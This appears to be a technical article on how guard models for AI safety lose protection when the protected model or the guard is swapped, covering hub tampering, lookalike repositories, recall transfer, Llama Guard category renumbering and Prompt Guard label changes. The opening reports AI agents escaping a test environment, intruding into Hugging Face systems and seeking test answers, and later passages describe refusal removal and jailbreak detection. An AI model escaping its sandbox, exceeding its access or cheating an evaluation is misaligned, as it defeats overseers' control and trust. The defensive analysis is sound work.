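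The agents came from OpenAI, which was measuring its models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, and the agents found an unintended way out of the test environment. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the intrusion was meant to alter anyone's model.

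The most important statement for operators in the July 16 disclosure is that Hugging Face had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications, which means that investigators saw no sign of a change. The company gave a stronger assurance about its software packages and container images, which it had "verified clean", meaning that investigators had checked the files and found them in order.

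On July 27, Hugging Face published a longer technical timeline of roughly 17,600 recorded actions, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down by day. About 12,700 of them fall between July 11, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and July 13, when the company shut them out. The timeline covers the actions Hugging Face was "able to recover", according to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, so it would omit anything the agents did that left no recoverable log.

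The agents also had more access than the first disclosure might suggest. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which goes through the later report, lists an internal database, a small number of source-control repositories and a stored secret containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys. The agents obtained write permissions, but this account does not specify whether those permissions extended to public models. Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit and no altered package or container image that had reached users. It also found no database changes, though that finding covers only changes made from the machines it examined.

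Even with these limits, the agents probably did not replace public models. They were after something else, outside forensic specialists helped with the investigation, and an upload by the normal route would have left a commit. If someone had altered a stored weights file directly, its SHA-256 hash would no longer match the one recorded in the repository. An operator who recorded the hash of a guard's weights before July 9 can compare it with the hash of a fresh download without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. Without such a record, the operator must rely on the company's statements and the hashes that the hub supplies.

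The disclosure also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. This advice matters to the developer of a guard because a stolen token with write permission would still work after the intruder had left Hugging Face's systems.

#### One hub behind both models

Operators often run the guard on its own server so that a fault in the protected model leaves the guard intact. But if both servers download their models from the same hub, an intruder at the hub or a mistake by its staff could alter both. A diagram of the servers would not show this shared point of failure.

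### Lookalikes and re-uploaded copies

In a lookalike attack, the model under the correct name stays unchanged, but the operator downloads a different model under a similar name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the security company's researchers found malicious code in the repository on May 7, 2026. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal data in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Privacy Filter is therefore a screening model too, though it protects personal data rather than judging whether content is harmful.

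The imitator had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without any message.

The repository reached first place on the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The number of real victims is therefore unknown and probably far smaller than the number of downloads. The case also shows that a high ranking is weak evidence of who published a model. Hugging Face removed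 the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

This was a real attack, but it did not replace anyone's model. A server configured with the name of OpenAI's own repository would still have loaded OpenAI's files. Most model servers run Linux, where the malicious program did not work, and the card's instructions relied on a person running the script. The likelier victim was a developer trying out the model on a Windows computer. Such a computer may hold keys and tokens for other services, and HiddenLayer advised victims to replace them all. If a stolen token allowed uploads to the hub, the thief could use it to change a genuine repository, though HiddenLayer does not report that this happened.

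The researchers linked the same malicious code to six more repositories, which another account uploaded on April 24. The repository names suggested versions of well-known models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and several contained "GGUF", a file format often used to run compressed models on ordinary computers. Volunteers regularly convert popular models to this format and upload them under their own names, so a familiar model name beside an unfamiliar owner does not look suspicious on the hub.

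Most of these re-uploads are probably honest, but they weaken the link to the original developer. Conversion changes the weights file, so its hash no longer matches the original's. An operator therefore cannot use the hash to show that the copy differs only in format. If the original developer later fixes a fault, the copy still has it until the uploader converts the model again. The uploader also controls every later commit to the copy. An operator who downloads a compressed guard from a volunteer's account therefore has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer named on the model card.

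An operator can check for a lookalike without special tools, because the wrong owner appears in the configuration file. Open-OSS is not OpenAI's account, and a colleague who compared the identifier with the link on OpenAI's website could have noticed the difference. This comparison works best before the first download. Once the wrong name is in the configuration, pinning it to a commit would only ensure that every server loads the same wrong files.

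## What happens to protection when the protected model changes

Changing the protected model can cause a loss of protection even if the guard's files, policy and server stay the same, because the guard only filters what the protected model writes. Whether the change happens at the hub or the operator chooses a different model, the new model may produce more harmful answers. The guard may also be worse at telling the new model's harmful answers from its harmless ones.

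### The residual harmful rate

Let h be the share of harmful requests that the protected model answers harmfully, and let r be the guard's recall on those answers. The guard misses a share 1 − r of them, so the residual harmful rate, the share of harmful requests for which a harmful answer reaches the user, is h(1 − r).

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the last three columns count answers per 1,000 harmful requests.

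| Protected model | h | r | Harmful answers written | Stopped by the guard | Reaching the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Replacement, same recall | 0.60 | 0.90 | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Replacement, lower recall | 0.60 | 0.70 | 600 | 420 | 180 |

In the second row, the guard is as accurate as before, but users receive thirty times as many harmful answers. In the third row, the guard also misses three times as large a share of harmful answers, so users receive ninety times the original number.

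In the formula, r is the guard's recall on the protected model's harmful answers. A safety test of the protected model alone gives only h, and a published benchmark gives the guard's recall on answers from other models. An operator who has both results therefore still doesn't know the residual harmful rate.

The value of h also depends on the requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports an audit in which language models sorted answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe ones. The chat model Baichuan2-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.00 percent of prompts in one test set (XSTest) and 13.46 percent in another (OR-Bench). These figures only approximate h because XSTest includes many harmless prompts, but the sixfold difference is still a reason to measure h on requests like those the application receives.

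### What ordinary changes do to h

A new release from the same developer is the most common change, and it can make a model less safe. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an automated search for prompts that drew harmful answers from four generations of Google's Gemma models. Success rates ranged from 12.3 to 33.7 percent, and Gemma 3 was clearly more vulnerable than the two generations before it and the one after.

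Prompts found against one model generation worked on another only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time. An operator who reruns the old model's test prompts on a new release could therefore get a low h even if the new release is just as vulnerable to prompts written for it.

Quantised copies of a model store its numbers at lower precision to use less memory. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that quantisation usually weakens safety but can also make a model refuse more, and that moderate compression to 4 bits sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

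*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives figures for a related technique, which compresses the model's working memory of the conversation instead of its weights. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3 percent at full precision, 65.0 percent at 4 bits and 34.7 percent at 2 bits. Mistral-7B's refusal rate also changed little at 4 bits, falling from 35.6 to 33.4 percent. But at 4 bits it answered about a fifth of the requests it had refused at full precision, and refused a similar number that it had answered. Many responses can therefore change while the refusal rate stays stable, and the newly answered requests may be on subjects where the guard's recall is lower. The result applies to quantised weights only by analogy.

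Fine-tuning (further training on a company's own examples) can also weaken refusals. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made several models' answers more harmful, with a larger increase in some newer models than in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers varied the share of harmful examples in the training data, so the results apply more to contaminated data than to ordinary customer-service conversations. They apply their proposed repair during quantisation, so a compressed copy repaired this way can be safer than the fine-tuned original.

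The largest increases in h come from derivatives whose makers deliberately removed refusals. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) tested six such models on 100 harmful requests each, and they failed to refuse between 75 and 98 percent. The derivative of Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 76 percent (95 percent confidence interval 66.8 to 83.3).

The effect also depends on the original model. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) applied two methods of removing safety alignment to six models. Depending on the method, refusals fell by 62 or 74 percent in ordinary chat models and by 45 or 29 percent in reasoning models, which had refused less to begin with.

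An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless or useless, so *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) ran two classifiers on the non-refusals from 42 models modified to stop refusing. Depending on the model, HarmBench's classifier labelled 48.1 to 88.8 percent of these answers harmful, and WildGuard, an open guard model, labelled 15.8 to 75.9 percent harmful.

Multiplying the lowest and highest figures from this study by those from the *Comparative Analysis* gives a range of 12 to 87 percent for h. The range is rough because the studies used different models and requests, but the illustrative value of 0.60 lies well inside it. The gap between the classifiers could mean that WildGuard misses many harmful answers from such models, or that the other classifier flags too many answers as harmful. Human labels would be needed to tell which.

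Changing the chat template can change h even if the weights stay the same. A new version may drop the developer's standing instructions or mark the user's turn differently than in safety training. The size of the effect would depend on the model, so an operator has to repeat the safety test after a template change even if the hash of the weights file is the same.

### Whether recall carries over to another model's answers

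In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on answers that ten open models gave to jailbreak prompts. They scored each guard by F1, which combines precision and recall. Llama Guard 3 scored 60.0 on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2 on answers from Starling. WildGuard's scores varied less, from 80.0 to 94.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that a guard generalises better if it is trained on answers from many models, as WildGuard was.

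F1 depends on how many of the answers are harmful as well as on the guard's accuracy, so Llama Guard 3's F1 on Llama 2's answers doesn't establish that its recall drops by a third. Suppose, for illustration, that a guard with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent classifies 60 answers. If 50 are harmful, it catches 45, misses 5 and wrongly flags 1, for an F1 of 94. If only 10 are harmful, the guard is just as accurate, but it catches 9, misses 1 and wrongly flags 5, for an F1 of 75.

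This could explain much of the variation. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest score on Llama 2, which would make sense if Llama 2 refused most of the requests. An unfamiliar writing style is a less likely cause for the Llama Guard models, because Meta trained them on answers from its own Llama models. The samples were also small, with 33 to 69 answers from each model.

A cautious model can make its guard look better than it is. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with answers from GPT-4, all nine guards had a calibration error of zero, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers explain that the jailbreaks had failed and that clear refusals are easy to classify. An operator whose protected model refuses nearly everything would see the same pattern in the guard's logs. The logs would contain too few harmful answers to estimate r, so the guard would not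 be properly tested until after the model was replaced.

*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence that recall differs between models. Li, Wang and colleagues collected 800 answers from four reasoning models, with about as many harmful as harmless answers from each, and had three experts label them. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 29.5 on Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers, 29.7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 56.9 on Grok-3's.

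When there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, F1 equals 2r / (1 + r + f), where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Because f lies between 0 and 1, an F1 of 29.5 or 29.7 means recall was at most 35 percent, and an F1 of 56.9 means it was at least 40 percent. Llama Guard 3 must therefore have caught a larger share of the harmful answers from Grok-3 than from the other two models. The numbers of harmful and harmless answers were only approximately equal, but the 35 percent limit assumes that the guard flagged every harmless answer, so the true gap is probably wider. The harmful answers also came from different requests, so some of the difference may come from the subjects of those requests rather than the models' writing.

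*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on answers from four models. On answers to plain harmful requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45 percent for answers written by Llama-3.1-8B to 58 percent for those written by the larger Gemma model. Guessing would give 50 percent on this balanced set. But the researchers labelled only answers that another classifier had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals. The study therefore shows that accuracy on contested answers depends on the answering model, but it does not measure recall on ordinary traffic.

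No protected model seems to be easy for every guard to judge. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) collected 54,179 answers from eight models to 6,795 harmful requests and gave them to five guards, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added to the request. The passages changed 8.4 percent of the verdicts on average. Llama Guard 2 and 4 changed their verdicts least often on answers from Gemma-7B, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also used as a guard, changed its verdicts most often on those same answers. Most of the answers had no correct labels, so the paper measured consistency, not recall. In a sample of 150 changed verdicts checked by hand, 64 percent had gone from right to wrong.

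*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained small research detectors on one model's output and tested them on another's. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores were 0.95 between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen but only 0.62 to 0.82 for detectors trained on the output of distilgpt2, a much older and weaker model. Replacing a protected model with a close relative may therefore reduce recall less than switching to a different model family.

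*ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard for specialised fields. When its developers used a stronger model to write the training answers, the guard improved on their own test but got slightly worse on public ones, whose answers mostly came from older or smaller models. This suggests that guards partly learn the writing style of the models that produced their training answers, so a guard could lose recall on newer models even if its own files never change.

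Recalibrating the guard may repair some of this loss. A guard scores each item and flags it if the score passes a threshold, and that threshold may be wrong for new material. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that recalibration raised WildGuard's F1 on unfamiliar compliance cases from 12.8 to 81.4, because its scores still separated the two classes well. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, moving the threshold hardly helped JailJudge, a classifier whose scores on Llama-3.1-8B's answers were close to random. To find out whether recalibration would help, an operator has to test the guard on labelled answers from the new model.

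### Language, style and visible reasoning

A replacement model may also write in more languages than its predecessor, which can expose a weakness in the guard that didn't matter before. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guards flag too few harmful requests in languages other than English. Their recall falls sharply, even though their precision stays high and their accuracy looks respectable.

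Training a guard on more languages may help. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a company's report on its own output guard, describes a second version trained on conversations in 17 languages. On a test of answers in 17 languages, it had an F1 of 83.1, against 78.1 for the best of the other guards, a version of Qwen3Guard. These scores are averages across languages, and the guard could still miss far more in one of them, so an operator needs the recall for each language that the new model will use.

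The evidence on style is mixed. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) had language models choose the safer of two nearly identical answers. According to the literature review in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, adding an apology to the start of one answer shifted the models' preferences by up to 98 percent. The review also cites *Know Thy Judge* (2025), which tested judges on restyled answers, among research showing that small changes in style can substantially increase missed harm. A new model that apologises before it complies might therefore get more harmful answers past a guard than one that complies bluntly, although choosing between two answers is a different task from classifying one, as a guard does.

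*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found much less sensitivity to style. The researchers reworded English instructions with typos, in four styles and through a human paraphrase. This changed at most 1.4 percentage points of verdicts beyond normal variation in any general-purpose guard. Translation had a larger effect on every guard that reacted at all. The study tested instructions to software agents rather than a chat model's answers, but the result suggests that an operator with little time should test languages before writing styles.

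Many applications built on reasoning models show users the model's reasoning as well as its answers, but most guards weren't trained on reasoning text. Li and colleagues tested six moderation tools on both, and every tool scored lower on the reasoning. Llama Guard 4's F1 fell from 44.7 to 29.3 on Grok-3's text, and WildGuard's fell from 53.9 to 21.4 on Claude Sonnet 3.7's, but Llama Guard 3 lost only 0.2 points on Gemini's. They also found that harmful detail could appear in the middle of a long chain of reasoning that ended in a safe conclusion.

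An operator who replaces an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model therefore has to decide whether to show users the reasoning. If the application displays the reasoning but leaves it out of the output check, as NVIDIA's sample configuration does, r is zero for any harm that appears only in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from users avoids this problem.

### When a second check multiplies the protection

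An operator might add an input guard to make up for a worse protected model. Suppose the input guard misses 10 percent of harmful requests, the model gives harmful answers to 60 percent of the requests that get through (h = 0.60), and the output guard misses 10 percent of those answers. If the two guards miss independently, the residual harmful rate is 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 6 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 60 for the output guard alone.

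The last factor, however, should be the output guard's miss rate on answers to the requests that the input guard let through. These harder cases may be hard for both guards. If the output guard misses half of them, 30 harmful answers reach users. If it misses all of them, the figure is 60 again, and the input guard has added nothing. All these numbers are illustrative. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered safeguards, proves more generally that several checks together never miss more than the best of them would alone, but that their miss rates multiply only if the misses are independent.

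In NVIDIA's example, the same Llama Guard checks both the request and the answer, so the two checks are unlikely to fail independently. The guard also sees the request when it checks the answer, and may rely on it too heavily. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the answer with a blank space, which cannot be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 62.9 percent probability of being safe after a harmless request and 16.4 percent after a harmful one. A guard that works this way partly repeats the input check, so it is likely to miss harm in the answer when the request looks harmless.

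Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their own guard also tended to judge the request rather than the answer. When they tested it on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same request, it classified both correctly in only 13.9 percent of the pairs. In nearly all of the harmful answers in its training data, the harm began with the first word, so the guard could do well in training by judging the request alone. The developers added 106,043 constructed answers and averaged the old and new weights, which raised the guard's mean F1 on six test sets from 72.8 to 83.6.

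Some newer guards seem to depend less on the request when judging an answer. In each of 250 pairs, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) attached the same safe answer to a safe request and an unsafe one. The study's own guard gave "unsafe" verdicts at rates that differed by only 6 percentage points between the safe and unsafe requests.

Buying the second guard from another company helps less than an operator might expect. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which models from different vendors gave the same wrong answer in most of the cases that both got wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, classifiers that were right on 51 to 59 percent of all answers were right on only 17 to 30 percent of the answers that every other classifier had misjudged. If their errors had been independent, they would have done about equally well on both.

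Two guards can also be weak in the same language. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, a language of southern India, written in another script. If the input classifier cannot parse it, the output classifier probably can't either, so multiplying miss rates measured in English would overstate the protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites older research showing that combining classifiers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Two guards with different training data and base models therefore protect better than two that have slightly higher individual scores but miss the same inputs.

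### What the guard still catches, and what text cannot show

Even at the lower recall in the first table, the guard stops 420 of the replacement's 600 harmful answers, compared with only 18 from the original model. An output guard therefore does the most good when the protected model has become much worse without the operator's knowledge, and this is the best reason to run one. It needs no information about the cause, since a careless fine-tune and a deliberate removal of refusals can both produce the same plainly harmful text.

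Recall on such text can be high. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 missed only 3.7 percent of the harmful answers in one HarmBench set of answers from various models, though it also flagged 35.3 percent of the harmless ones. It missed between 35.6 and 46.0 percent on three other sets. The sets differ in their requests and labelling rules as well as in the answering models, so these differences cannot be attributed to changing the model alone.

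An output guard also covers harm that no check of the request could find. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about how poisonous a pesticide is, where the answer turns into instructions for making a poison after several paragraphs. An input guard should let this question through, so only a check of the answer can stop the instructions.

A guard that reads only text is easier to keep when the protected model changes than a native guard, which depends on one model's internal values. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that one native monitor's recall fell from 99.5 to 61.6 percent when the researchers moved it to a different model, then rose to 76.0 percent after calibration. A text guard may also lose recall, but it still receives the same kind of input.

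Some harm is not visible in the text. If the protected model can send emails or change files, a tool call may do the damage while the answer reads "Done". HaloGuard 2.0 covers tool calls only where they appear as text in the answer. A guard also cannot tell from an answer alone whether a dose is right for a patient the model has never described, or whether a program the model recommends is safe on the user's system. Someone may collect harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful, even though the guard classified each piece correctly. Harm that the written policy does not mention will also pass, even if the guard applies the policy perfectly.

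A tampered model may produce harmful output that a guard does not recognise. The guard's verdict also does not identify which model wrote the answer. A sudden rise in blocked answers can alert an operator that the model has been replaced, but there may be no rise if the guard misses most of the new model's harmful answers.

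## What happens to protection when the guard model changes

A guard's verdict depends on more than its weights. The chat template gives the guard its task, the policy defines the categories of harm, and the application's code turns the reply into a decision to allow or block. Some guards return a score, which the code compares with a threshold. If an operator installs new weights, or the hub supplies them, the template, policy, code and threshold may still fit only the old guard.

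A mismatch is easiest to repair when it causes a visible failure, such as an error message or an application that refuses everything. If the application blocks only some harmless messages, the problem takes longer to notice, but users eventually complain. The worst outcome is that harmful answers reach users while the servers run normally and the logs show no errors. If recall falls to zero, the residual harmful rate is the same as without a guard.

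### What an update can gain

Operators usually change a guard because the new version is better. Meta's model card *Llama-Guard-3-8B* compares Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 2 on English answers from an internal test set. Llama Guard 3 had a higher F1 score (93.9 versus 87.7) and a lower false-positive rate (4.0 versus 8.1 percent).

An operator who compared the scores on the two models' separate cards would see a much smaller gain, but scores for two versions are comparable only if they come from the same test. Meta had earlier reported an F1 of 91.5 and a false-positive rate of 4.0 percent for Llama Guard 2 on a different internal test set. Against those figures, F1 rises by only 2.4 points and the false-positive rate doesn't fall.

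The gain also varies by language. In Meta's multilingual test, the false-positive rate rose in three of the seven languages (French, Portuguese and Spanish). For Spanish, F1 barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.1 to 2.3 percent. A Spanish-language service with similar traffic would block 23 of every 1,000 harmless messages instead of 1.

Meta also publishes a compressed, 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3 in a separate repository. It is about 40 percent smaller, and Meta describes the effect on performance as very small. In Meta's test, recall fell from 93.1 to 92.5 percent on English answers and from 80.5 to 78.5 percent on answers in other languages. The drop in other languages means the guard misses 20 more of every 1,000 harmful answers, which an operator might accept for a cheaper server but should know about.

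An overall score can hide large differences between categories. Llama Guard 2 missed 4.2 percent of the answers about violent crime in Meta's test, but 26.3 percent of those about indiscriminate weapons and 27.7 percent of those about self-harm. The card for Llama Guard 3 has no such breakdown, so an operator who is mainly worried about weapons can't tell from it whether the new version is better at detecting answers about them.

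A new version may also cover less than the old one. Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard* describes how the company generated synthetic examples to correct weaknesses in the first version of its prompt-injection classifier. Recall and precision rose slightly in the second version, but Protect AI also removed most jailbreaks from the training data, because it wanted a separate model to detect them. An application that switched to the second version would run without an error, because the labels are the same, but it could miss jailbreaks that the first version caught.

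### The template and the policy text

In Meta's sample code for Llama Guard 3, the program passes only the conversation to Transformers. The chat template in the repository adds the task and the list of categories. If Meta uploaded a new template, an unpinned guard could apply a different policy with the same weights. NVIDIA's integration avoids this because its policy text is in the application's prompts file.

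An outdated prompts file can undo part of an update. NVIDIA's example uses LlamaGuard-7b and labels its categories O1, O2 and so on. If an operator switches to Llama-Guard-3-8B but forgets to update the prompts file, the guard receives a policy with six categories, although Meta trained it on 14. Harm that falls only under the missing categories may go unflagged, and code that expects the new model's S codes may not recognise the old O codes.

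Operators cannot easily predict how closely a guard will follow a policy that differs from the one it was trained on. Meta trained Llama Guard 2 partly on examples in which a rewritten policy reversed the correct verdict, which should make its verdicts depend on the policy in its prompt. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 does not mention this step. A guard trained on fixed categories might keep applying them regardless of the prompt, and only a test with the operator's own prompt can show whether it does.

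The policy text can differ even for a single guard version. Under specialised advice, Meta's prompt-format page, *Llama Guard 2*, covers only financial, medical and legal advice. Meta's model card for the same guard also covers answers that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. An operator who copied the shorter text would leave out those answers, though the guard might still flag some of them because of its training.

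The template can also be left out. Llama Guard 2 is a language model, and Meta warns that it can complete any text. If a user's question arrives without the template, the guard may answer the question instead of classifying it. Conversely, if the operator's prompt file contains the full template and the server then adds the one from the repository, the guard receives two sets of instructions. The consequences of either mistake depend on how the application handles a reply that is not a proper verdict.

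### The renumbered categories of Llama Guard

Meta added a defamation category at S5 in Llama Guard 3, which moved the seven Llama Guard 2 categories from S5 onwards up by one, and added two more categories at the end. According to the two model cards, S8 meant indiscriminate weapons in Llama Guard 2 and means intellectual property in Llama Guard 3, where indiscriminate weapons are S9.

NVIDIA's integration flow blocks every message the guard classifies as unsafe, so the renumbering does not affect it. It matters for an application that acts only on certain codes. Suppose a company runs a writing assistant for novelists. Crime, insults and sex are common in fiction, so the company ignores most categories and blocks only S4, S8 and S10. The following table shows what happens if the company replaces Llama Guard 2 with Llama Guard 3 without updating that list.

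| Category | Code in Llama Guard 2 | Before the swap | Code in Llama Guard 3 | After the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | S4 | Blocked | S4 | Blocked | No change |
| Intellectual property | S7 | Allowed | S8 | Blocked | Wrong blocking |
| Indiscriminate weapons | S8 | Blocked | S9 | Allowed | Silent passing |
| Hate | S9 | Allowed | S10 | Blocked | Wrong blocking |
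| Suicide and self-harm | S10 | Blocked | S11 | Allowed | Silent passing |

The table assumes that the guard classifies each answer correctly and gives one code. If the protected model wrote instructions for a chemical weapon, Llama Guard 3 would return "unsafe" and S9, and the application would show the instructions to the user because S9 is not on its list. A test of the guard alone would count the classification as a success. The guard can return several codes, so the application would still block such an answer if one of the other codes were on its list.

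The company might not find the real problem from complaints. Novelists would probably report that the assistant had begun to refuse scenes with hateful characters. If the company then removed S10 from the list, the complaints would stop, but answers about weapons and self-harm would still pass.

An application that blocks everything except certain codes has the same weakness. A medical chatbot using Llama Guard 2 might exempt S5, the code for specialised advice. After the swap, medical advice would fall under S6, so the chatbot would refuse the questions it was built to answer. The operator would notice the refusals on the first day, but would be much less likely to notice that the S5 exemption now allows defamation.

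Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 have separate repositories, so an upload by Meta would not cause this swap by itself. Somebody has to choose the new model, but that can take a single edit. In NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, a sample configuration sets the model to meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B in one line. If the people who run the server load Llama Guard 3 under the old name, that line stays the same, and the developers who wrote the list of codes may never hear of the change.

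Besides renumbering the categories, the new list in Llama Guard 3 adds defamation and elections. Meta left these out of Llama Guard 2 because judging them requires current facts and a way to establish whether a statement is true. It still recommends more complex systems for services that are highly sensitive to these categories. After the update, an operator who blocks everything the guard labels unsafe will also block statements it flags as defamation or election misinformation, and some of those statements may be true.

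Other members of the series differ less. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* gives Llama Guard 4 the same numbering as Llama Guard 3, so a list of category codes should still work after that update. According to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, the smaller Llama Guard 3 has 13 categories and lacks the fourteenth, code interpreter abuse (S14). An operator who switches to it to save money may keep a rule for S14 that never takes effect.

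Storing category names instead of codes would help only if the names come from the policy the guard received. In Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, the wrapper code that loads the guard and interprets its replies takes the name for each code from a table for Llama Guard 3. If the server were running Llama Guard 2 instead, the wrapper would label an answer about nerve gas as an intellectual-property violation.

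### Labels and thresholds in Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard is Meta's small classifier for prompt injections and jailbreaks. It returns a probability for each label instead of writing a verdict. The first version, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, has the labels benign, injection and jailbreak. The second, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, has only benign and malicious.

The new label names can also mislead developers. A comment in Meta's sample code gives MALICIOUS as the output for an attack, but according to Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2*, the repositories supply only the generic names LABEL_0 and LABEL_1. The sample output in dtx's *Llama Prompt Guard Models*, documentation for a security-testing tool, also contains LABEL_0. If these two sources are right, a developer who relied on Meta's comment would search for a label that never appears.

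| What the application's code does | Effect after a swap from version 1 to version 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the third probability, as in Meta's sample code for version 1 | The third probability does not exist, and the program reports an error | Visible failure |
| Blocks if the label is JAILBREAK | The label for an attack is LABEL_1, and the code finds no match | Silent passing |
| Blocks unless the label is BENIGN | Harmless prompts have the label LABEL_0, and the code blocks them all | Wrong blocking, soon noticed |
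| Blocks if the second probability is high | The second probability now covers all malicious prompts | Works, but with a different scope |

The error in the first row is the best outcome, provided the application doesn't treat a failed check as permission to continue. The last row is less safe than it looks, because Meta also changed what the guard should detect. Version 1's "injection" label covered any instruction that seemed out of place, such as a request on a web page to recommend one product over all others. Meta advised developers to filter web pages and tool results for both injections and jailbreaks, but to filter users' messages only for jailbreaks.

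Meta dropped the injection label in version 2 because its aim had proved too broad to be useful. The guard now classifies a prompt as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The request to recommend a product does not, so letting it through would be correct under version 2's definition. An operator who used version 1 to screen web pages could lose protection against such requests even after updating the code correctly. Protect AI's update went in roughly the opposite direction, so two guards described as prompt injection detectors may catch different things.

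Meta reports that, on a private English benchmark, the share of attacks caught rose from 21.2 percent with the first version to 97.5 percent with the second, with each version set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. The first version was already good at ranking prompts, however. It had a 98.7 percent chance of scoring a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, compared with 99.8 percent for the second.

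Both results can be true because the ranking score averages over all prompts, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless prompts. In version 1, almost four-fifths of the attacks scored below the top 1 percent of harmless prompts. An operator who set the threshold high enough to avoid false positives would have let most attacks through. Meta attributes the improvement to a training change that penalises overconfident scores on harmless prompts.

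The comparison gives no threshold values, and the operator has to find the right one for each version. Other developers' thresholds are not a safe guide because they differ. The dtx tool counts a prompt as malicious if its score is above 0.8, while Mozilla.ai's wrapper chooses the more probable label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. With the same weights, a prompt that scores 0.7 would pass in dtx but count as malicious in Mozilla.ai's wrapper.

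Llama Guard also has a threshold, but it is easier to overlook. Meta evaluated Llama Guard 2 by using the probability of the first token of its verdict as a score, with a threshold of 0.5. Code that reads only the word "safe" or "unsafe" discards this probability. An operator who wanted fewer false positives would have to change the code to read it, then retest the threshold after every guard update.

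Independent results for Prompt Guard 2 vary more than Meta's. Mozilla.ai measured a recall of 97.3 percent on one set of attacks, close to Meta's figure, but an F1 of only 23.5 on another dataset. Meta's second test suggests a smaller gain. It used AgentDojo, a test environment for software agents, and allowed each guard to reduce the agents' usefulness by 3 percent. Version 1 prevented 67.6 percent of attacks, and version 2 prevented 81.2 percent. The improvement therefore depends heavily on the test, and an operator should not expect the benchmark's fourfold rise in recall on real traffic.

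Many operators have yet to make this update. The hub lists about 4.5 million downloads of the first version, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*. Its repository last changed in November 2025, 16 months after its creation. Without a recorded commit, an operator can't tell whether the guard itself changed.

### How code reads an unexpected reply

A guard that writes its verdict as text may instead refuse to discuss the topic, answer the user's question, or reach its length limit before it gives a verdict. The parser, which is the code that reads the guard's reply, then has to handle a reply with no verdict.

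The parser in Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3 marks a message as not valid if the guard's reply contains the word "unsafe", in capitals or lower case, and as valid otherwise. An empty reply therefore makes the message valid, and so does a refusal or an answer to the user's question, unless it contains that word. If a faulty template made the guard answer messages instead of classifying them, the application would let almost everything through without an error. The parser does keep unknown category codes in the result, without a name, so a new category remains visible to the application.

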